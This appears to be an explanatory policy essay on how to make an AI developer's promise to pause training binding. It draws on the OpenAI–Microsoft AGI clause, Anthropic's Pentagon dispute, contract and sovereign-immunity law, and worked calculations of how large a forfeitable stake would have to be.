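Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had built such a system, and Microsoft's licences would not cover it, according to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*.

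Like a pause covenant, this required giving up something commercially valuable once a capability was reached, partly for the public's benefit. It was not a pause covenant, however, because OpenAI could continue training.

The companies later redefined the trigger. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report that their 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were due, about $100 billion. The Decoder noted that OpenAI didn't expect its first profitable year until 2029, so Microsoft faced little risk of the trigger being met for some time. The new trigger was easier to measure, but it was based on profit rather than on what the systems could do.

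The clause also made it harder to raise money. By late 2024, Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and OpenAI was considering removing the clause to attract more, according to Data Center Dynamics. Altman said at the time that the founders originally had no idea how much capital the company would need.

In 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft each wanted something from the other. OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and an investment led by SoftBank depended on finishing the conversion that year. Microsoft could block the conversion under approval rights dating from 2019, according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire. But Microsoft risked losing access to future models if OpenAI's board declared AGI.

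OpenAI and Microsoft settled in October 2025 and agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It could also pursue AGI on its own. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but no longer had to give Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing power.

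On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI also won the right to sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

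| Version | Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | What Microsoft loses if it has |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Its licence to AGI systems |
| October 2025 | A panel of experts, after OpenAI declares it | Rights to confidential research methods, and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
| April 2026 | Apparently nobody | Apparently nothing |

The panel lasted six months, apparently without judging a claim. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that the vague trigger was the problem. Catastrophe bonds have moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place, and drug mergers often tie payments to regulatory approval by a fixed date.

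The two companies removed the clause by agreement, so a clear trigger would not have kept it in place, though it would have prevented a dispute about whether AGI had arrived. Each revision made commercial sense for both companies, and no one else had a contractual right to object.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contractual terms barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February.

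The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security under two statutes, when it could have let the contracts run down in the usual way. Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, observed that the government had invoked a rarely used law. President Trump and Hegseth also told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and banned defence contractors from doing business with it even on unrelated work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic. In an April order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a federal appeals court in Washington said that Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms had prompted the label.

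The courts have since split. On 27 August the California court set aside one of the two designations. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September the Washington appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 procurement law.

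The 2018 law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes each new version's behaviour through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. They also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

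Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion, and argued that the law doesn't cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until a court intervenes, the Pentagon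 can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring the model from defence work.

The dispute was about limits on use, but the majority's reasoning might also apply to a pause. Under that reasoning, a developer that withdrew a model because of a pause covenant would be denying the model's function, even if its intentions were good. A developer that had promised an investor or a charity that it would pause could come under the same pressure from an agency that wanted its next model, even if the government wasn't a party to the covenant.

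Anthropic refused to drop its use limits and lost a large customer, which is good evidence that a developer will sometimes keep a restriction that loses it business. But in the same week, it dropped its unconditional promise to pause, which no counterparty could enforce. If it had kept that promise, it might have lost its place among the leading developers.

### A government that prefers speed

The administration showed little interest in enforcing a slowdown after the heads of the leading developers endorsed one on 12 September 2026. The accord it signed with them that month required no pause.

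Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their appeal was either a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. The dare was fair, since antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, but a company that did so would bear the whole burden.

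Officials who wanted to waive a pause could also defend the waiver by pointing to competition with China. Amodei himself wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China. An agency could cite any new Chinese model as proof that the lead was gone.

An agency that held a pause covenant might not need to waive anything formally. It could fail to ask for an inspection, much as the Interior Department never demanded any security under its 2024 offshore rule. It could also negotiate a release, as the Commerce Department did when it freed Intel from most of its grant conditions.

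### How governments escape their own promises

A government may also have made promises, such as guaranteeing to buy a developer's models if the developer pauses as agreed. Two legal doctrines make a government's promises less secure than a company's.

The sovereign acts doctrine protects the government from contract claims when a general public measure prevents it from performing. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant bought silk from the army. A government ban on shipping silk by rail delayed delivery, and the price fell in the meantime. The US Supreme Court refused him compensation because a private seller wouldn't have been liable for the ban either.

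Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts won't read a contract as giving up a sovereign power, such as the power to change the law, unless the contract says so unmistakably. So a developer couldn't enforce the government's vague promise to "support" a pause after Congress changed its mind.

The government lost on both doctrines in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones whose debts exceeded their assets. In return, regulators let the buyers count the gap as capital for decades. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, which left three buyers short of required capital. Regulators seized two of them.

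The US Supreme Court held the government liable. In the main opinion, Justice David Souter reasoned that the regulators had promised to cover the banks' losses if the law changed, not to keep the law unchanged, so the promise did not limit Congress's power. The sovereign acts defence failed because the 1989 law was largely aimed at releasing the government from its own contracts.

*Winstar* suggests that in a pause agreement, a government's promise never to change the law would probably fail, but a promise to pay a stated sum if a change of law ended the pause might survive. An agency generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided, so it would need the funds in advance.

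Even then, the developer or fund would get money rather than a pause, and might wait a long time for it. Glendale, the only one of the three banks that regulators didn't seize, won about $381 million in a case that lasted until 2004, 15 years after Congress changed the law.

Congress can also release a developer from private contracts. The Defense Production Act lets the president order companies to put government work first, and protects them from damages or penalties for acts that result from obeying those orders. If the president used it to order a new model for national defence, an investor or charity might be unable to collect the developer's stake.

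### Designs that resist a waiver

Schelling suggested one remedy: if the buyer of the house had made bets with many people, the seller might find it too expensive to bring them all into the negotiation. A developer could similarly give 1,000 people or organisations an equal right to enforce its covenant, and make any waiver require the consent of them all. If each held out for $1 million, the total of $1 billion would exceed the $900 million the developer hoped to gain.

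Requiring everyone's consent is essential. Large loans usually let lenders who hold more than half of the debt waive most covenants, so the borrower doesn't need the other lenders' consent. But for most publicly sold company bonds, American law since 1939 has generally prevented a majority of holders from taking away another holder's right to payment. This protects small investors, but it also lets a few of them block a rescue that would help everyone.

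The beneficiaries also need a legal right that the original parties can't cancel. In American contract law, the two parties can generally change a promise made for someone else's benefit until that person relies on it, sues to enforce it, or accepts it at either party's request. The parties can give up this power in the contract itself. A 1999 English statute gives similar protection. The developer should therefore name the beneficiaries in the contract and have them accept in writing on the day it signs.

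A beneficiary with little at stake may still not bother to sue. Congress could help by copying the Clean Water Act, which lets affected citizens sue polluters after 60 days' notice if the government isn't already pursuing the case diligently. Penalties go to the US Treasury, and the court can make the polluter pay the citizens' legal costs. A 60-day notice period would be too long for enforcing a pause, and most citizens would struggle to show that a hidden training run had harmed them personally.

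An irrevocable trust can keep the stake away from a developer that changes its mind, but some irrevocable trusts can still be ended. In many states, the person who set up a private trust can end it if every beneficiary agrees. A charitable trust is harder to undo because the state attorney general can object and a court usually has to approve major changes. But attorneys general also negotiate. In 2025, those of California and Delaware let OpenAI's conversion go ahead after the company made some concessions.

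With automatic forfeiture, nobody has to demand the money. The escrow agent would pay the neutral fund on a fixed date unless the tester had certified that the developer kept its pause, so an embarrassed agency or friendly investor could not waive the penalty by doing nothing. The parties could still cancel the agreement beforehand, or the fund could return the money afterwards, so the contract has to forbid both. Pressure could also shift to the tester.

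A delay before any amendment takes effect makes a waiver less valuable. In the earlier example, each month of training was worth $150 million. The 60-day delay in the sample covenant would leave four months of the pause to waive, so the developer could still offer up to about $600 million for a waiver. A delay longer than the pause would make a waiver worthless. The parties could still amend the contract well before a trigger, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, but they would have to predict the test result that far ahead.

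These protections could replace clause 6 of the sample covenant:

> 6. Each Beneficiary in Schedule D has accepted this agreement and may enforce it. No waiver, and no amendment that weakens a duty, takes effect until every Beneficiary has consented and 12 months have passed since the Developer published it. No party or Beneficiary may accept anything of value for consenting. The Fund may not return forfeited money to the Developer or its affiliates.

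The ban on paying beneficiaries for a waiver would be the hardest part to enforce. A developer could reward an investor with cheap shares in its next funding round, or a charity with free use of its models, without mentioning the pause. Choosing beneficiaries that do no business with the developer would help, although few large organisations may meet that condition for long.

### When a pause should end early

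A covenant that nobody can waive would also enforce a mistaken pause. The test that triggered the pause might have used questions that had leaked into the training data, making a harmless model look dangerous. Another company might already have published a model with the same capability, so stopping one developer would protect very few people. During a wave of cyberattacks, the paused model might be the best tool for finding and fixing the flaws that attackers were using.

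False alarms could be expensive. If a fifth of all triggers were false alarms, and each caused a six-month pause that cost the developer $900 million, the average waste would be $180 million per trigger. A review that caught every false alarm after one month would reduce this to $30 million. Developers would also be more willing to sign a covenant that allowed such a review.

Outsiders bear much of the harm from a bad waiver, so the parties should not decide on waivers themselves. Waivers should still be possible, and an arbitrator who gains nothing from more training could end a pause early if new evidence showed that the test was wrong or the danger had passed. A payment to the investor or a rival's progress would not count as such evidence.

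An exception for rivals' progress is difficult to write. Anthropic rewrote its policy because it feared that careless competitors would overtake a developer that paused. But some rival will nearly always be making progress, so a broad exception could excuse almost any breach. A narrower one might apply only if the tester found that a competitor had already released a model with the same dangerous capability and no comparable safeguards.

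The developer will also want an end date, since nobody can write good tests for the models of the 2030s. A covenant could last three years and allow no waiver in that time. To stop the developer from letting it lapse just as its models become dangerous, the covenant could require a decision on renewal a year before it expires and stay in force until the end of any pause already under way.

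## How large a stake would have to be

A covenant that nobody can waive will still fail if the developer gains more by breaking it than it expects to forfeit. The necessary stake therefore depends on how much training during the pause is worth to the developer and how likely it is to lose the stake if it trains. For a company worth about $1 trillion, even a 10% gain from cheating could require a cash stake of $200 billion. If cheating could triple the company's value, the company might not own enough to forfeit.

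### When keeping the promise pays

The following calculation uses invented values for illustration. Let *Vc* be the developer's value if it complies with the pause, and *Vb* its value if it breaks the pause. Let *q* be the chance that it loses its stake if it breaks the pause, which requires someone to discover the breach, prove it and collect the stake. Assume for now that the developer's owners care only about their average financial result.

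With a cash stake *S*, a company that breaks the pause ends up with *Vb − qS* on average. It does at least as well by pausing if

*qS ≥ Vb − Vc*

If the owners would instead forfeit a fraction *f* of the company's shares, a breach leaves them with *(1 − qf)Vb* on average. They do at least as well by pausing if

*qf ≥ 1 − Vc/Vb*

Suppose the company would be worth $900 billion if it paused and $1,000 billion if it trained, and would have an even chance of forfeiting its stake if it trained in breach of the agreement. It would gain $100 billion from the breach, so a cash stake would have to be at least $200 billion. A stake in shares would have to be at least 20% of the company.

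Now suppose the forbidden model would make the company worth $3,000 billion, and pausing would leave it worth $900 billion. The gain is $2,100 billion, so the cash stake has to be $4,200 billion. The company couldn't pay that even after a successful breach, which makes it judgment-proof. The formula for shares gives 140%, so forfeiting every share wouldn't be enough either.

The result depends heavily on *q*:

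| Chance of losing the stake | Modest prize ($1,000 billion): cash | Modest prize: shares | Huge prize ($3,000 billion): cash | Huge prize: shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $400 billion | 40% | $8,400 billion | Impossible |
| 50% | $200 billion | 20% | $4,200 billion | Impossible |
| 75% | $133 billion | 13% | $2,800 billion | 93% |
| 95% | $105 billion | 11% | $2,211 billion | 74% |

Better enforcement can deter a breach even when the owners have no more shares to stake. Owners who stake every share still gain from a breach whenever *Vb* is greater than *Vc/(1 − q)*. For a company worth $900 billion after a pause, *Vb* would have to exceed $1,800 billion if the chance of forfeiture is 50%, and $9,000 billion if it is 90%. Spending money on inspectors and rewards for informants may therefore do more to deter a breach than adding the same amount to a deposit.

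Shares also have an advantage over cash, because the fraction required depends only on the ratio between the company's value if it pauses and its value if it doesn't. Suppose the company tripled in size before any pause began, and would be worth $2,700 billion if it paused and $3,000 billion if it didn't. A 20% stake would still be just enough, because it would have grown to $600 billion. A $200 billion cash deposit would be only a third of what was needed, which is the power shift problem applied to a company.

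Shares don't fully solve that problem. If the company would be worth $3,000 billion by continuing but only $900 billion by pausing, a 20% stake would grow to $600 billion if it continued. With even odds of forfeiting that stake, the owners would expect to lose $300 billion, which would still leave them $1,800 billion better off than if they had paused.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI could put up

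Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). By 3 December the price had passed $122, and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the company's value at nearly $2.2 trillion.

Other reports give lower values because they count fewer shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) notes that the $1.5 trillion figure is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares that holders of options and similar rights could still claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, valued the company at about $1.1 trillion when the price was $85. A covenant that stakes a percentage of the company has to specify which share count it uses.

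OpenAI has not listed its shares. It reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The table adds Anthropic's revenue and commitments from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and OpenAI's revenue as reported by The Next Web in November:

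| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | About $2.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| Spending commitments | About $895 billion | Include $250 billion promised to Microsoft in 2025 |

At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Oreskovic reported that the listing and a related share sale could bring in another $118 billion. A $200 billion deposit would take about three-quarters of the combined $264.6 billion. Anthropic has already committed far more than that combined sum to future spending, mostly on computing.

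Those commitments also make a pause more expensive. *Anthropic’s S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed $630 billion of computing contracts and can't cancel 70% of them by value. It must pay that $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. If the payments fell evenly over six years, about $37 billion would come due during a six-month pause. Anthropic could use some of the idle chips to serve customers, but probably not all of them at a profit. A developer that expected to be bound by a covenant could ask its suppliers for the right to postpone deliveries during a pause. This would narrow the gap between *Vc* and *Vb*, so a smaller stake would be enough.

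A warrant that gave the neutral fund 20% of Anthropic would take no cash from the business, but it would be large enough to need a shareholder vote. The seven cofounders could probably win that vote without other shareholders' support. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single "Class F" share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

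The value of a breach cannot be estimated from the stock market, however. Anthropic lost nearly $500 billion of market value in its first four trading days (Duprey, 2026, *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*), then gained more than that back by 3 December. Ordinary swings of that size would hide a $100 billion difference between pausing and training. OpenAI raised money weeks after halting its training in September, at a valuation below the $1.4 trillion it had first sought (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*), but nothing shows whether the halt affected the price.

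The developer's own forecasts would be better evidence, but it has a reason to understate them when it negotiates the stake, so the counterparty should ask for more than its best estimate. The counterparty should also avoid fixing the amount in dollars, because the company's value may rise. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), investors agreed in February 2026 to put $110 billion into the company at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, or $840 billion after it. A stake worth 5% of the company would then have been $42 billion, but by November that sum would have been only 3.4% of the company's value.

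### Surety limits and statutory fines

No American surety could write a $200 billion bond alone. The Treasury's Circular 570 lists each approved surety's limit for a single bond, which is a tenth of its capital and surplus. A surety would therefore need $2 trillion in capital and surplus to write this bond.

Berkshire Hathaway's American insurers had a combined surplus of about $310 billion at the end of 2024. Even if the Treasury treated them as one company, their limit would be about $31 billion. All American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of roughly $1.1 trillion, so they could cover about $110 billion if each joined in up to its limit. A bond could secure a stake in the low billions, or a small part of a larger one.

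Existing fines for AI developers are much smaller:

| Law | Maximum fine | Compared with a $200 billion stake |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million for each violation | 0.0005% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.0015% at most |
| EU AI Act, for providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | About 1% |

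The last figure is based on an assumed yearly revenue of $68 billion, four times what Anthropic took in from July to September. A developer with that revenue could be fined at most about $2 billion. New York's attorney general would have to prove nearly 67,000 repeat violations to reach $200 billion in penalties.

SB 53 comes fairly close to enforcing a pause, though none of these laws orders one. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets California's attorney general seek a fine if they don't follow it. A developer that wrote a pause into its framework and then ignored the pause could owe up to $1 million for each violation. It could instead rewrite the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

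The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the provider to withdraw it, which is a stronger power than the fine. Losing a market that brought in, say, a tenth of that $68 billion would cost the developer $6.8 billion a year. Like withholding electricity from a data centre, either measure reduces what the developer gains from a breach.

A legislature could set a fine as a percentage of a developer's market value. Such a fine would grow with the prize and avoid the penalty doctrine. A fine of 20% would be far larger than any in these laws, and the developer would certainly challenge it as excessive.

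### Fourteen days, six months or no end date

A short wait needs a much smaller stake than a long one. One rough way to price a delay is to assume that the company earns everything it would have earned anyway, only later. If investors discount future profits by 10% a year, a company worth $2.2 trillion loses about $8 billion of value by moving all its profits back 14 days. The table assumes an even chance of forfeiture:

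| Length of the pause | Value lost by pausing | Cash stake | Share stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $8 billion | $16 billion | 0.7% |
| Six months | $102 billion | $205 billion | 9% |
| No end date, leaving the company worth $600 billion | $1,600 billion | $3,200 billion | Impossible |

The figure for 14 days is probably too high for the wait that Anthropic has promised, because the company can still sell the new model during those days. But a developer may lose customers as well as time when it delays. If a six-month pause also cost the company a tenth of all its later profits, the value lost would rise to $312 billion and the share stake to 28%.

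By the same method, each day of delay costs the company about $570 million. A $1 billion security at even odds would therefore protect a pause of less than a day. The $2.4 billion trust built from 2% of revenue would protect a pause of about two days. Stakes of that size can still show which developers are willing to accept some outside control, but they won't stop a company that weighs them against what it would gain by breaking the pause.

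A developer has the most to gain from breaking a pause at the start. With one month of a six-month pause left, it could gain only a month by cheating, so a stake that was large enough on the first day would by then be about six times what it needed to be. In a halt with no end date, the gain from cheating doesn't shrink in this way, which is another reason to give a pause a fixed length and make any extension depend on a new finding.

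### How rivals change the calculation

Rivals affect both what a developer loses by pausing and what it gains by cheating. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) is the standard simple model of a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's progress is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

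A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at *1 − e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s − d*, for a payoff of about *s − d*. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets *s(1 − e)*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is better whenever *s* is greater than *d/e*, so *d/e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

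In the model, extra teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger. Better information about who is ahead can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win. This is a problem for a joint pause covenant, which might require developers to tell each other when a model fails a dangerous-capability test. An auditor could reduce the problem by announcing that a pause had begun without saying whose model had triggered it, though insiders might guess whose it was.

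The model has no penalties, but it is easy to add one. If the runner-up expected to forfeit *p* for cutting its safety to overtake, its payoff from doing so would fall to *s − d − p*, and the leader could maintain a safety level of *(d + p)/e*. An expected forfeit of 0.1 from the runner-up's stake would raise the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.6, the same effect as increasing its lead by 0.1.

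Axios described the choice facing the companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but any company that slows alone risks defeat. Binding a rival doesn't automatically make a small stake sufficient, because a developer that cheats while everyone else has stopped may gain an even bigger lead. The following invented figures assume an even chance of forfeiture:

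| What the rival does | Developer's value if it pauses | Value if it trains | Cash stake | Share stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains in any case | $700 billion | $900 billion | $400 billion | 44% |
| Pauses, and keeps pausing after a breach | $950 billion | $1,200 billion | $500 billion | 42% |
| Pauses, but resumes within weeks of a breach | $950 billion | $970 billion | $40 billion | 4% |

The rival's right to resume makes the biggest difference, but only if the rival learns of the breach in time. If the rival discovers a hidden training run after it has finished, resuming may pose no threat to the developer that broke the pause.

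### The founders' own shares

Each of Anthropic's seven cofounders owned between 237 million and 241 million shares after the listing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Each holding was about 1.3% of the fully diluted company, and all seven made up about 9%. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued them together at $99 billion in October, at the last private price. They were worth $142 billion just after the listing and about $204 billion at the price of 3 December, so a stake of a fifth of these shares would have doubled in value in less than six weeks.

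A stake posted by the founders can be much smaller than one posted by the company, because the founders receive only part of the gain from cheating. Suppose again that a breach would raise the company's value from $900 billion to $1,000 billion. One founder's shares would be worth about $13 billion after the breach, including a gain of $1.3 billion. At even odds, she would need to stake $2.6 billion. The seven founders together would need to stake about $19 billion, compared with $200 billion for the company.

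A company that gained $100 billion could easily get round this by giving its founders $19 billion in new shares to replace the ones they lost. The covenant would have to forbid the company from compensating them in any form for years afterwards, including through unusually generous pay.

The founders may also care about other things more than money. If the same founder would give up $6 billion to be the first to build a very powerful AI, deterring her would take a stake of $14.6 billion, more than all her shares are worth. If she intends to give away 80% of her shares and counts only the other 20% as hers, she would cheat if she valued being first at more than about $1 billion. A charitable founder may therefore be harder to deter with money than a greedy one. Even losing all her shares wouldn't make her poor, since each cofounder sold about $280 million of shares in the listing.

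Such a leader might respond more to losing control. Forfeiting ordinary shares would hardly affect the founders' control of Anthropic, because their majority comes from the Class F share, which has no economic value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company indefinitely through that share, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A covenant could make the Class F share forfeitable to an independent trustee. The founders would lose no money, but they might lose the power to decide what happens to the model they had trained. The forfeiture would have to take effect within days, before they could use the model.

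### Governments that cover the loss

A government could undermine a stake by secretly promising to repay what the developer forfeited. If it promised to repay three-quarters, the $200 billion deposit would have to rise to $800 billion, and the 20% share stake to 80%. If it promised more than four-fifths, no share stake would be large enough even for the modest prize.

Openly repaying the developer might be unpopular, but a government could do it indirectly by placing a large order for the developer's models. Officials could also excuse the repayment by saying that it protected people's pensions. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth was in the same shares. The developer could promise in the covenant to hand any such compensation to the neutral fund, but the arbitrator would struggle to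 prove that an ordinary-looking defence contract was compensation for a forfeited stake.

A government that wanted the pause could lower *Vb* directly by refusing to buy a model trained in breach or by forbidding its sale. A smaller stake would then be enough.

### Whether any stake could be enough

The best argument that no penalty can work is that a company can lose only what it has, while the gain from breaking a pause has no obvious limit. If the first company to build AI that improves itself can take most of the world's AI profits, a penalty sized to today's companies is trivial. Leaders who think a rival would be reckless with such a system may also feel a duty to build it first, and would consider the forfeited money well spent.

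Anthropic's filing supports part of this. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the company's core plan is to have its AI improve itself, that it says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and that it won't slow down alone beyond admitting outside evaluators. If he is right, a pause on self-improvement leaves *Vc* very low. The chance of forfeiture might also fall sharply after a successful breach, since a company with a decisive lead could buy off its opponents or become too important for any government to punish.

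The best reply is that a breach only improves the developer's chance of winning the race, so the stake only has to outweigh that improvement. Suppose winning is worth $10 trillion and losing is worth nothing. A developer with a 30% chance of winning is then worth $3 trillion. If training through a six-month pause raised its chance to 32%, it would be worth $3.2 trillion, and with even odds of forfeiture, a stake of 12.5% of its shares would be enough. If the prize were ten times as large, the required stake would still be 12.5%, because the forfeited shares would also be worth ten times as much. At the same odds, even a stake of all its shares would be too small if the breach more than doubled its chance of winning.

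This reply is convincing for a pause early or in the middle of a race between several strong companies, when no single training run decides the outcome. It also gives a reason to demand shares instead of cash, since a cash deposit would have to grow with the prize. The reply is much weaker near the end of the race. If one more run would raise a developer's chance of winning from 30% to 90%, even a stake of the whole company would deter it only if the chance of forfeiture was at least two-thirds. A developer that close to winning would also be the hardest to catch in time and the most able to resist a court.

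A personal stake would do little to deter leaders who would sacrifice their fortunes to win. But they still need engineers, cloud providers and lenders to carry out a large training run, and most of these would rather keep their money. If they too had to forfeit money for taking part, a determined chief executive might be unable to find enough help. A developer whose AI agents did most of the work would need far fewer people, though.
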